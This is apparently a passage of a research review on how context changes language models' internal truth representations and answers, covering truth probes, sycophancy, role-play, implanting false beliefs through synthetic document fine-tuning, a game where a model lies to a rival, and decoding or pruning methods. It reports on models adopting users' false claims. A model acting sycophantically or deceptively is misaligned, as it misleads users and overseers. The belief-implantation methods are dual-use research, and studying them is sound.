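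*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on another in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. They almost entirely failed on sycophantic answers, in which the model dropped its own answer for one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. The probes ranked an honest answer above a sycophantic one only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet a probe trained on all the sets together did well on every set, so the model's states contained the information that the narrower probes missed.

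Accepting a user's claim is thus one of the cases where an ordinary truth probe is least reliable. Post-training seems to make this worse. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 74 percent on sycophancy in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 59 and 62 percent in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along the most general truth direction slightly lowered the model's performance, while steering along narrower directions made it more confident in correct answers. A probe may therefore be able to detect the most general signal even if that signal has little effect on the model's answers.

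### Supporting and contradicting sentences

Researchers trained most early truth probes on isolated sentences. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) added premises before the sentences. One question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises stated that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of being true of 0.50 when no premise came first. The average rose to 0.78 for answers that the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers that they contradicted.

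These premises were true, so the result shows that context moves the probe, but it doesn't show that a false claim would move it. When the prompt labelled the same premises incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41, so the premises still pushed the probe slightly in their original direction. Irrelevant text also moved the probe. Unrelated sentences had about 0.9 times the effect of the relevant premises, and random characters had about the same effect as the premises. Training the probe on examples with premises cut both effects to a little over half.

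Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama-2-13B's internal representation of the premises towards "false" along the probe's direction. The probe's output for the answers those premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. The direction seems to play some part in drawing inferences from context, although the researchers measured the effect using that same direction, not the model's answers.

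Context can also change which direction separates true from false. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the direction with and without a passage in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two were almost at right angles in early layers and drew closer in the middle layers, but never coincided. The angle was larger for passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge than for passages that agreed with it. The contradicting passages were also longer (82 words on average, compared with 51), which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a probe fitted to bare statements points in a somewhat wrong direction when text precedes them.

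### Conversations that invert the answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a probe throughout whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no". They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the model's internal state at that word. They then trained the probe, a logistic regression, to distinguish factual from non-factual answers using these states. Because they supplied the answers, they could score both, including the one the model would not have chosen.

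They summarised the scores as a factuality margin:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a_i⁺ is the factual answer to question q_i, and a_i⁻ is the non-factual one. For the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative total means the probe scores false answers higher than true ones on average.

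In the first test, a user announced that it was opposite day, and two sample questions with inverted answers followed. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, and the margin turned negative. A direction fitted to ethical questions flipped in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that they had found a direction for the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day prompts among its training examples, labelled according to the real facts. The new direction had to work whether or not the prompt inverted the answers, and they used it for the main experiments.

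They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends by calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly after each conversation.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
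|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The margin followed the same pattern, staying roughly constant for general questions but becoming negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. This inversion appeared in every layer where the probe worked reliably. The correct answer is debatable for some questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences (the researchers counted "no" as the factual answer), so the chakras conversation is better evidence.

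The margin changed in much the same way whether Gemma was given a consciousness conversation written for it or the researchers held the conversation with Gemma directly. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model over whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In the chakras conversation, the user then called the conversation an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. After this exchange, the margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive.

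Stories had far less effect. When Gemma's turn contained a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that civilisation barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved the margin somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. The position of the claims cannot explain this difference, because they appeared in the model's own turn in both the stories and the conversations. The model asserted the claims as itself in the conversations but was plainly writing fiction in the stories.

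The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker inversion, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not test it further. The main findings therefore come from a few conversations and one model family.

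The effect of steering also depended on the point in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, at the token before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "yes". With no conversation, pushing the model's state along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. But in the consciousness conversation, its effect was about the same before and after. Because this direction comes from a different token position, the experiment does not establish that the inverted margins caused the inverted answers.

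### Playing a historical figure

The conversations led the model into a role step by step, whereas Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) assigned roles directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* A model that says the Earth orbits the Sun will deny it when playing Aristotle, and they wanted to know whether anything inside the model changes too. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A probe that tracked only present-day truth should score both sets as equally false.

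They created the personas in four ways: a prompt describing the character, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, fine-tuning on 300 replies in character, and Open Character Training. The last trains the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here mostly bad medical advice.

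With the prompt, Llama answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character every time. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that prompts, biographical examples and ordinary fine-tuning barely moved the probe's score towards "true". The table gives their results for the three kinds of training in Llama, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. To test whether a model would defend a claim, they presented the claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

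| Training | Shift of the probe towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover all 13 kinds of claim in the test. The first two rows show that behaviour can change a lot while the probe's reading changes little. Open Character Training made the model defend its character's false beliefs more than four times as often as ordinary fine-tuning did, but it moved the reading only 0.07 further towards "true".

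The personas did affect the probe's scores, which fell less with the prompt for false statements the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 personas. But the size of such effects depends on how they are measured. At layer 56, the gap between the two sets for models fine-tuned on replies was +0.93 in the probe's raw units, but −0.03 on the calibrated scale with a probe retrained on each fine-tuned model. Some of the paper's other figures come from layer 30 of Llama, where a probe trained on plain text was no better than chance at recognising true statements in chat format, although it worked well at layer 56.

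The defence test also needs a baseline, because models sometimes give up true statements too. Models fine-tuned on replies in character defended only 65 percent of true statements that the character would have accepted, and the misaligned Llama defended 35 percent of ordinary truths. A model that gives up a claim under mild pressure may therefore just give way easily, whatever it represents as true. But the gap between 65 percent for truths and 14 percent for the character's errors is too large for that to be the whole explanation. The models also often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

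### Facts in a prompt and facts trained into the weights

A persona prompt mostly leaves the model to infer what the character believes. Slocum and colleagues instead stated false facts directly and compared prompting with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the target model on documents that another language model has written as if the false fact were true. For each fact, they used 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. To make the comparison fair, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one.

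They tested 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and grouped them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model knew:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
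- egregious errors, such as the false law of gravity.

Their three measures of depth were generality, robustness and internal representation. For generality, the model had to use the fact in tasks that did not mention it. For example, if cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, ovens wear out sooner, which affects an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. For robustness, the model had to keep treating the fact as true while criticising a text that stated it, or while a second model argued against it for four turns. The table summarises the results.

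| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact trained in through documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and estimates that depend on the fact | Model usually applies it, less so if egregious | Model usually applies it, less so if egregious |
| Criticism and debate | Model often abandons it | Model mostly keeps it, unless egregious |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually scores it as true, unless egregious | Usually scores it as true, unless egregious |
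| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods | Detects it | Detects most, but misses the most plausible |

With a prompt alone, the probe usually scored the false version of a claim as true and the real version as false, which was the criterion for success. Yet the model often abandoned the same kind of claim in a debate. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not really change what the model believes.

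One of their robustness tests is less fair to prompting than the debate is. It told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This conflicts with the earlier instruction in the prompted model's context, whereas the trained model had no earlier instruction. A drop in the prompted model's score may therefore show only which instruction it followed.

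The study by Slocum and colleagues seems to disagree with the finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that a prompt barely moves the probe, even though both used Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts probably explain much of this. Slocum and colleagues' prompt argued for a specific fact as persuasively as possible, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt described a person and didn't state the disputed facts. Slocum and colleagues also counted only whether the probe's output flipped between two competing answers, which a modest shift can cause.

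Both methods worked less well when the new facts contradicted basic knowledge. Even after training on 40,000 documents, the model's belief in egregiously false facts was fragile. Across all 24 facts, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before this training explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well the training worked on most measures. The stricter probe, tested on a smaller Llama model, failed to detect any of the trained-in facts about events after the cutoff and missed three of the five about earlier events.

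This fits the central claim, but many of the false versions of events after the cutoff were already plausible to the model before any training. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, and the false versions often stated that these had not happened.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether training could make a model treat a fact in its prompt as something it already knows. They trained a model, mainly Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured the share of replies that acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This share was 9 percent for the original model, which nearly always named the prompt as its source when it acted on a fact. It rose to 65 percent after training on 100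 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

They also used a refined version of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. In the original model, these words were prominent when the prompt contained a false fact, so the model seemed to represent the fact as false even while complying. After the training, the words were no more prominent for false facts in the tag than for true ones. When challenged, the trained model still gave up a claim more readily than a model trained on documents about that one claim.

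Facts about events after the training cutoff scored lower in these tests than in those by Slocum and colleagues, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. This does not count against the central claim, because the scoring treated that attribution as a failure even though it was correct, and a model with no memory of an event has good reason to cite the prompt.

### Changed belief, adopted role or a probe that fails

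Text in the context does not change the weights, so a "changed belief" can only mean that the model uses the same knowledge differently while the text is there. On this reading, a persuasive prompt changes what the model treats as true, which is why the model applies the false fact in distantly related estimates and why the probe flips. A model that abandons the claim in a debate may still have believed it earlier, because the opponent's arguments are also new information, and they are correct. It is harder to explain why the margin in Lampinen and colleagues' debate reversed with every change of speaker, although both speakers' arguments stayed in the context.

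Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the changes as role-play, in which the model represents a claim as factual if it fits the part the model is playing. This would explain both the debate and the weak effect of stories. In a further test, Slocum and colleagues told Llama to pretend that a false fact was true, and it did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. Persuasive prompts produced much the same pattern, so in these tests a prompted "belief" looks a lot like pretence. But assigning a role outright moved the probe very little in Sturgeon and colleagues' study, which weakens the role-play reading. Perhaps the representation changes only if the model has already asserted the particular claim, as it had in the conversations.

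The third possibility is that the probe stops measuring truth when the context changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a simple game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot learn to distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two always match. In a version of Gemma trained to play the game, such a probe almost always ranked the two values in the wrong order when the model was talking to a rival. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, read the true bit perfectly from the same internal states. The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have been detecting a copy of it. Even so, the example shows that a probe can score far below chance while the true bit is still readable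 from the model's internal states.

The opposite-day training was a precaution against this problem, but it rules out only the simplest version of it. In both replayed conversations, the margin stayed positive on the general questions that Gemma still answered correctly and turned negative on the topics where most of its answers were wrong. A direction that tracked the answer suited to the conversation, with a learned exception for opposite day, would produce the same pattern. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a probe on the true answers within such conversations, so their results cannot show whether Gemma still represented those answers elsewhere.

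There is better evidence that models retain the correct answer when the false claim is short, such as one sentence about the capital of Poland. Most of the models in *Three Regimes* returned to their stored answers when told to use their own knowledge.

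## Steering and blocking updates, and what it costs

Researchers can make a model rely more on its context or its memory by scaling attention heads, as JuICE does, by steering along a fitted direction, or by changing how many errors the training text contains. With each method, someone has to choose which one the model should rely on more. A chatbot's developer cannot make one choice for all questions, because the chatbot should accept the true report of Maduro's capture and reject an invented story from a propaganda network.

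An intervention succeeds only if the model then rejects unsupported falsehoods and still accepts well-supported corrections and new facts. A lower acceptance rate is not enough. If a model accepts 90 percent of well-supported corrections and 60 percent of unsupported falsehoods, halving both rates makes it accept half as many falsehoods, but it also makes it ignore most corrections and shrinks the gap between the two rates from 30 points to 15.

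Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge whether an update is warranted from the support available when the model makes it, because a credible source can be wrong and an unsupported guess can be right. Most tests of interventions instead check whether the final answer is true, which is easier to score but penalises a model for accepting a claim from a credible source that happened to be wrong.

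### Amplifying the effect of the context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which leaves the weights alone and changes how the software scores each next token. The model processes the question twice, once with the context and once without, and each candidate token y receives the score

score(y) = (1 + a) · log p(y | with context) − a · log p(y | without context).

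This equals the ordinary log-probability plus *a* times the change that the context caused. The method has no effect if the context doesn't change the probabilities. If the model has no stored answer and gives every city the same probability without the context, the subtracted term is the same for every city, so the method only sharpens the preference the context created.

Suppose a passage states that London is the capital of France. A model gives London a probability of 0.4 and Paris 0.6 with the passage, and 0.01 and 0.95 without it. For a = 1, the formula gives London a weight of 0.4² / 0.01 = 16 and Paris 0.6² / 0.95 ≈ 0.38, so London ends at about 98 percent. A negative value of a shifts the answer towards the model's memory. For a = −0.5, the weights are √(0.4 · 0.01) ≈ 0.06 and √(0.6 · 0.95) ≈ 0.75, so London ends at about 8 percent.

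The model gave Paris a higher probability than London in both runs, but any value of a above about 0.1 makes it answer London. Context-aware decoding can therefore cause an error the model would not otherwise have made.

Shi and colleagues set a to 1 for conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, the questions with swapped names, the method raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. On MemoTrap, where the model must give a proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than early", its score rose from 25.8 to 50.6 percent. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B improved much less on NQ-Swap, from 73.0 to 77.1 percent, perhaps because it already followed passages closely. In the OPT family, larger models gained more on both tests.

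These tests score an answer as correct when it matches the context. On NQ-Swap, the correct answer is by design a false statement taken from the passage, so a test of resistance to misinformation would count the same answers as failures. The method also roughly doubles the computation per token.

Even when the context is reliable, a fixed positive a can reduce accuracy if the context rarely conflicts with what the model already knows. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that context-aware decoding lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percent when conflicts were rare. The paper's method first predicts whether a conflict exists, then decodes differently depending on the prediction.

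### Why no fixed setting works

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put several such methods into one formula. With τ = 1 + a, the adjusted probability of a token is proportional to

p(y | without context)^(1−τ) · p(y | with context)^τ.

Setting τ to 0 gives the model's answer from memory and setting it to 1 gives its ordinary answer. Values in between blend the two, and values above 1 push beyond what the model would say with the context in front of it. Let L₀ be the log-odds of one answer over another without the context and L₁ the log-odds with it. The adjusted log-odds are then (1 − τ) · L₀ + τ · L₁, a straight line in τ, and the preference reverses at

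τ* = −L₀ / (L₁ − L₀).

If the context reverses the model's preference, τ* lies between 0 and 1. The setting τ has to be above τ* when the context is right and below it when the context is wrong. A single setting works for both cases only if the thresholds for true passages are lower than those for false passages.

To measure this, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench. They asked each model about every fact in three wordings, without context. They counted the fact as known if the model got all three right and as wrongly remembered if it got all three wrong, and excluded the rest. They then tested three situations, with 400 questions in each:

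- **Correction:** the model's stored answer is wrong and the passage is right.
- **Resistance:** the stored answer is right and the passage contains a swapped, false one.
- **Agreement:** both are right.

Changing τ improved one ability but weakened the other. At τ = 0, Llama3-8B answered 92 percent of the resistance questions and 2 percent of the correction questions correctly. At τ = 0.75, its resistance accuracy fell to 18 percent and its correction accuracy rose to 71 percent. Above τ = 1, resistance accuracy fell to almost zero in every model.

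Their alternative, Adaptive Regime Routing, sets τ separately for each token by comparing the model's highest probability with and without the context. If the context raises that probability, τ is 1 + s. Otherwise, it is 1 − s. The strength s measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. In the London and Paris example, the highest probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6 when the passage is added, so the method gives more weight to memory. With s at about 0.22, τ is about 0.78, which lowers London's probability from 40 to 21 percent.

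The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model | Correction: ordinary | Correction: context-aware | Correction: adaptive | Resistance: ordinary | Resistance: context-aware | Resistance: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 |
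| Llama2-13B | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 |

The adaptive method made the models resist far more false passages, but it lowered correction by 2 to 4 points in three of the four. This improves on a fixed setting, though the models still lost most of their originally correct answers. One likely reason is that a convincing false passage also raises a model's confidence. If the passage about London had raised London's probability to 0.97, the method would have treated this as evidence that the passage was right and increased the probability further.

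Context-aware decoding did badly even on correction, where the passage is right and the method should help. Much of this came from the form of the answers, which were scored by exact match. With τ well above 1, Llama3-8B tended to give the right answer and then keep copying the passage, Qwen2.5-7B cut "Alexander Fleming" down to "Alexander", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced strings of underscores. All of these count as wrong, so the low scores do not mean that the models rejected the corrections.

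On four ordinary question sets with reliable contexts, the adaptive method beat ordinary decoding in only 8 of 16 comparisons. Its largest loss was on Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4 to 48.4 percent. It also needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens, which many commercial services do not provide.

Detecting a conflict seems easier than deciding which source to trust. Yang and colleagues compared models' internal states on conflicting and consistent versions of the same input. For most kinds of conflict, a signal in the middle to late layers ranked the conflicting version above the consistent one more than 85 percent of the time. But Jiang and colleagues found that knowing only that the model's top answer differed with and without the passage was hardly better than chance at showing which source to trust. Comparing the model's confidence with and without the passage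 worked better.

### Training on several kinds of conflict at once

A model could also learn from examples when to accept a claim. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, used reinforcement learning on a mixture of context-memory conflicts and conflicts between documents. They first asked each question without documents, then chose the documents according to whether the model had been right:

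| Model's answer without documents | Context-memory conflict | Conflict between documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right | One to three misleading documents | One supporting document and one to three misleading ones |
| Wrong | One supporting document | One supporting document and one to three misleading ones |

The model earned a reward for the correct answer, whichever source it came from. In ordinary GRPO, the size of each update depends on how far an attempt's reward lies from its group's average. In Qwen2.5-7B, conflicts between documents persistently produced larger updates than the other kind of conflict.

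ReCon corrects the imbalance during training. Whenever one kind of conflict produces clearly smaller updates, ReCon takes recent questions of that kind on which every attempt failed. It selects a failed attempt in which the model was uncertain and close to the right answer, returns to a point where the model's uncertainty rose sharply, and lets the model continue from there several times. It adds the new attempts to the next update.

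Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on the test questions rose from 76.6 with GRPO to 82.8 with ReCon. A score of 100 would mean that every answer shared all its words with the correct one. The score for context-memory conflicts rose from 74.2 to 83.0. Training took 8.6 hours with ReCon and 7.3 with GRPO. ReCon still scored 82.4 when Ma and colleagues limited it to GRPO's number of attempts, so extra attempts do not explain the gain. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 4.4 points and Qwen2.5-3B by 7.

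Training on one kind of conflict and then the other worked worse than mixing them. When Qwen2.5-7B trained first on conflicts between documents and then on conflicts between context and memory, its final score on document conflicts was 70.8, compared with 78.4 after mixed GRPO training. The opposite order hurt performance on context-memory conflicts instead. Developers who train for one kind of conflict at a time may therefore undo some of their earlier work.

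The context-memory score combines questions on which the model should resist misleading documents with questions on which it should accept a correction. If the two were equally common, a model could score 83 by getting 83 on each, or 96 on one and 70 on the other. Ma and colleagues do not report the two scores separately, so the result does not show that ReCon improved both. ReCon also requires someone to label the kind of conflict in every training example.

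### Keeping, revising and ignoring

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed stored knowledge from the problem. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, gives a model a fixed list of hypotheses and adds evidence over several turns. After each turn, the model must list every hypothesis that is still possible, and a program computes the exact answer.

In one of the two tasks, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers, such as "ascending order" or "sum greater than 10". If the evidence is that 3, 8, 1 fits the hidden rule, "ascending order" is impossible and "sum greater than 10" remains possible. If a later turn corrects the evidence to say that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the model has to drop "sum greater than 10" and restore "ascending order". In the other task, the model has to work out which faults in an electrical circuit could explain a series of instrument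 readings.

Xu and colleagues counted three kinds of failure: changing the list when the new evidence is redundant (failure to stay), keeping a wrong list after a correction (failure to update), and changing a correct list because of irrelevant text (failure to isolate). The irrelevant text praised a wrong hypothesis, attributed it to an authority, or added time or emotional pressure. The table gives the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B.

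| Version | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolate | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Told how to track evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

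These rates are strict, since one failure in several repeated runs counts against the model. Instructions hardly helped. Reinforcement learning cut failures by an average of 70.9 percent across two models and both tasks, and scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed. The reward was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one: the number of hypotheses the two lists shared, divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

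Training improved both stability and revision, unlike in most results on this subject. If it had only made the model less likely to change its answers, the model would have failed more often after corrections. The training examples contained no irrelevant text, so the model became better at resisting such text by learning to follow the evidence.

The researchers then took the average difference between the internal states of the trained and untrained models and added it to the untrained model's states. This steering reduced failures by 46.1 percent on average. But for the rules task, they built and tuned the steering on cases that the untrained model had got wrong and the trained model had got right, so the test could not show whether steering caused errors in cases the untrained model had got right.

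BeliefTrack is easier than ordinary conversation in one respect, because it clearly marks which text is evidence. An authority's opinion is irrelevant there by definition, but in a conversation about medicine, a specialist's opinion is often the best evidence available. Xu and colleagues warn that a model which filters too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback. Their results show that models can learn to follow a known rule about what counts as evidence, but they don't settle how models should treat a claim whose value as evidence is uncertain.

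### Sycophancy and useful correction

A model shows factual sycophancy when it adopts a user's unsupported false claim on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings rewards agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues argue that much factual sycophancy is part of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answer based on information in its context. If so, reducing sycophancy may also make a model less willing to accept corrections.

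They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added to each question a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They kept that option the same and varied the source of the endorsement: the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

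The models adopted false claims from every kind of source, but far more often from credible sources than from users, and somewhat more often from users than from acquaintances. They adopted the false answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. When the user and a source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer more often chose the option endorsed by the source that seemed more trustworthy.

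Models were especially likely to accept answers from the lookup tool, but most were nearly as likely to accept an answer when the user only said that a tool had returned it. Sensitivity to apparent support is therefore a weakness as well as a strength, because anyone can make up such a report.

The researchers also varied the audience to test whether the models were trying to please the user. In one condition, the user would see the answer and could respond, while in the other, only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both conditions. Separate checks confirmed that the models could identify who would see the reply and act on that information.

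This is good evidence that the models did not agree merely because they expected the user to read the answer. It is weaker evidence about where the tendency to agree came from. Training for approval could produce a tendency that persists even when no user will read the answer, and the models in both conditions were told that only factual correctness affected the score. The experiment also measured the models' answers, not whether they represented the claims as true, and that representation can itself change during a conversation.

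### Less sycophancy, fewer corrections

Shapira and colleagues next compared how often a model adopts the same suggestion from a user and from a credible source. In half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of suggestions from users and 27 percent from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent and 98 percent. Opus would score much better on a test of deference to users alone, but it also did not adopt almost three quarters of the suggestions from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy.

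Neither pair of figures is desirable, but Sonnet distinguished more sharply between credible sources and users. Its odds of adopting a suggestion were about 14 times as high for a credible source as for a user, compared with only about 1.4 times for Opus. This comparison is rough because the odds come from averages over many questions. Still, it suggests that Sonnet, the more sycophantic model, was also more sensitive to credibility, which a sycophancy score alone would not show.

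A difference between two models could just reflect how firmly each holds its answers, so the researchers also applied mitigations to each model. They used two system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and they also steered the two open-weight models. The models then adopted suggestions less often from both users and other sources, although neither prompt mentioned other sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

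Prompts can also lower accuracy on knowledge tests. The milder prompt told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to check the user's claims. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the rate of giving in to users from 57.4 to 21.8 percent on new questions in familiar wordings. But accuracy fell from 57.0 to 35.9 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 62.4 to 37.2 percent on TriviaQA. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same prompt lowered the rate of giving in by only 3 points and TriviaQA accuracy by 17.

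### Removing 1,000 weights

To test whether sycophancy and useful updating share parts of the network, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user, and another 512 of ordinary answers that they wanted to preserve. For a weight w and a response with loss ℓ (the negative log of the response's probability), setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately

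Δ = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

If w is 0.5 and the slope ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.02, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.01 and make the response slightly less likely. The researchers averaged this estimated change, Δ, over the sycophantic examples. They left unchanged the weights that mattered most for the ordinary answers, whether removing them would raise or lower the loss. From the rest, they chose the 1,000 whose removal should most suppress sycophancy, about one in ten million of the model's weights, and set them to zero.

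Llama then gave in to users on 37.5 percent of new questions, down from 57.4 percent, and Qwen on 29.4 percent, down from 51.3 percent. Both also gave in less often when users argued for the wrong answer or challenged the model after its reply. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

The models also became less responsive to claims from outside sources and to correct suggestions, although the examples used to choose the weights contained neither. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds towards the answer it asserted. The wrong answers are for questions the model first answered correctly, and the correct answers are for questions it first got wrong.

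| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User asserts the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the effect of a user's wrong claim by 35 percent, but it reduced the effect of a reliable source's correction by 53 percent, even though that effect is worth keeping. In Qwen, the reductions were 42 and 25 percent, so the intervention reduced the effect of wrong claims more than that of corrections. The trade-off therefore differs between the two models, and a better choice of weights might improve it.

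The models mostly kept their general ability, with no score falling by more than about 4 points across twelve tests of reading, knowledge, programming and learning from examples. One task gave ordinary categories arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", and the models had to learn from examples in the prompt what each label meant. On the version about film reviews, Llama's score fell from 90 to 88 percent and Qwen's rose from 62 to 68. This task is the study's closest test of novel facts, because the models have no stored meaning for the labels in that role. Learning something new from the context may depend on different weights from those used in giving up an answer, though 100 questions per version are too few to detect small losses.

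The researchers selected weights a second time, using only examples in which the models had followed reliable sources. Of these 1,000 weights, 38.8 percent in Llama and 30.2 percent in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set, compared with 1 percent or less of the weights selected for recalling trivia. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, the two sets shared 84.7 percent of their weights in Llama and 69.9 percent in Qwen. The overlap between sycophancy and following reliable sources was therefore a little under half the overlap between the two sycophancy selections.

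Shapira and colleagues take the partial overlap as evidence of a shared mechanism, and with billions of weights to choose from, an overlap of a third cannot be chance. But the weights that don't overlap could equally be a starting point for reducing sycophancy alone.

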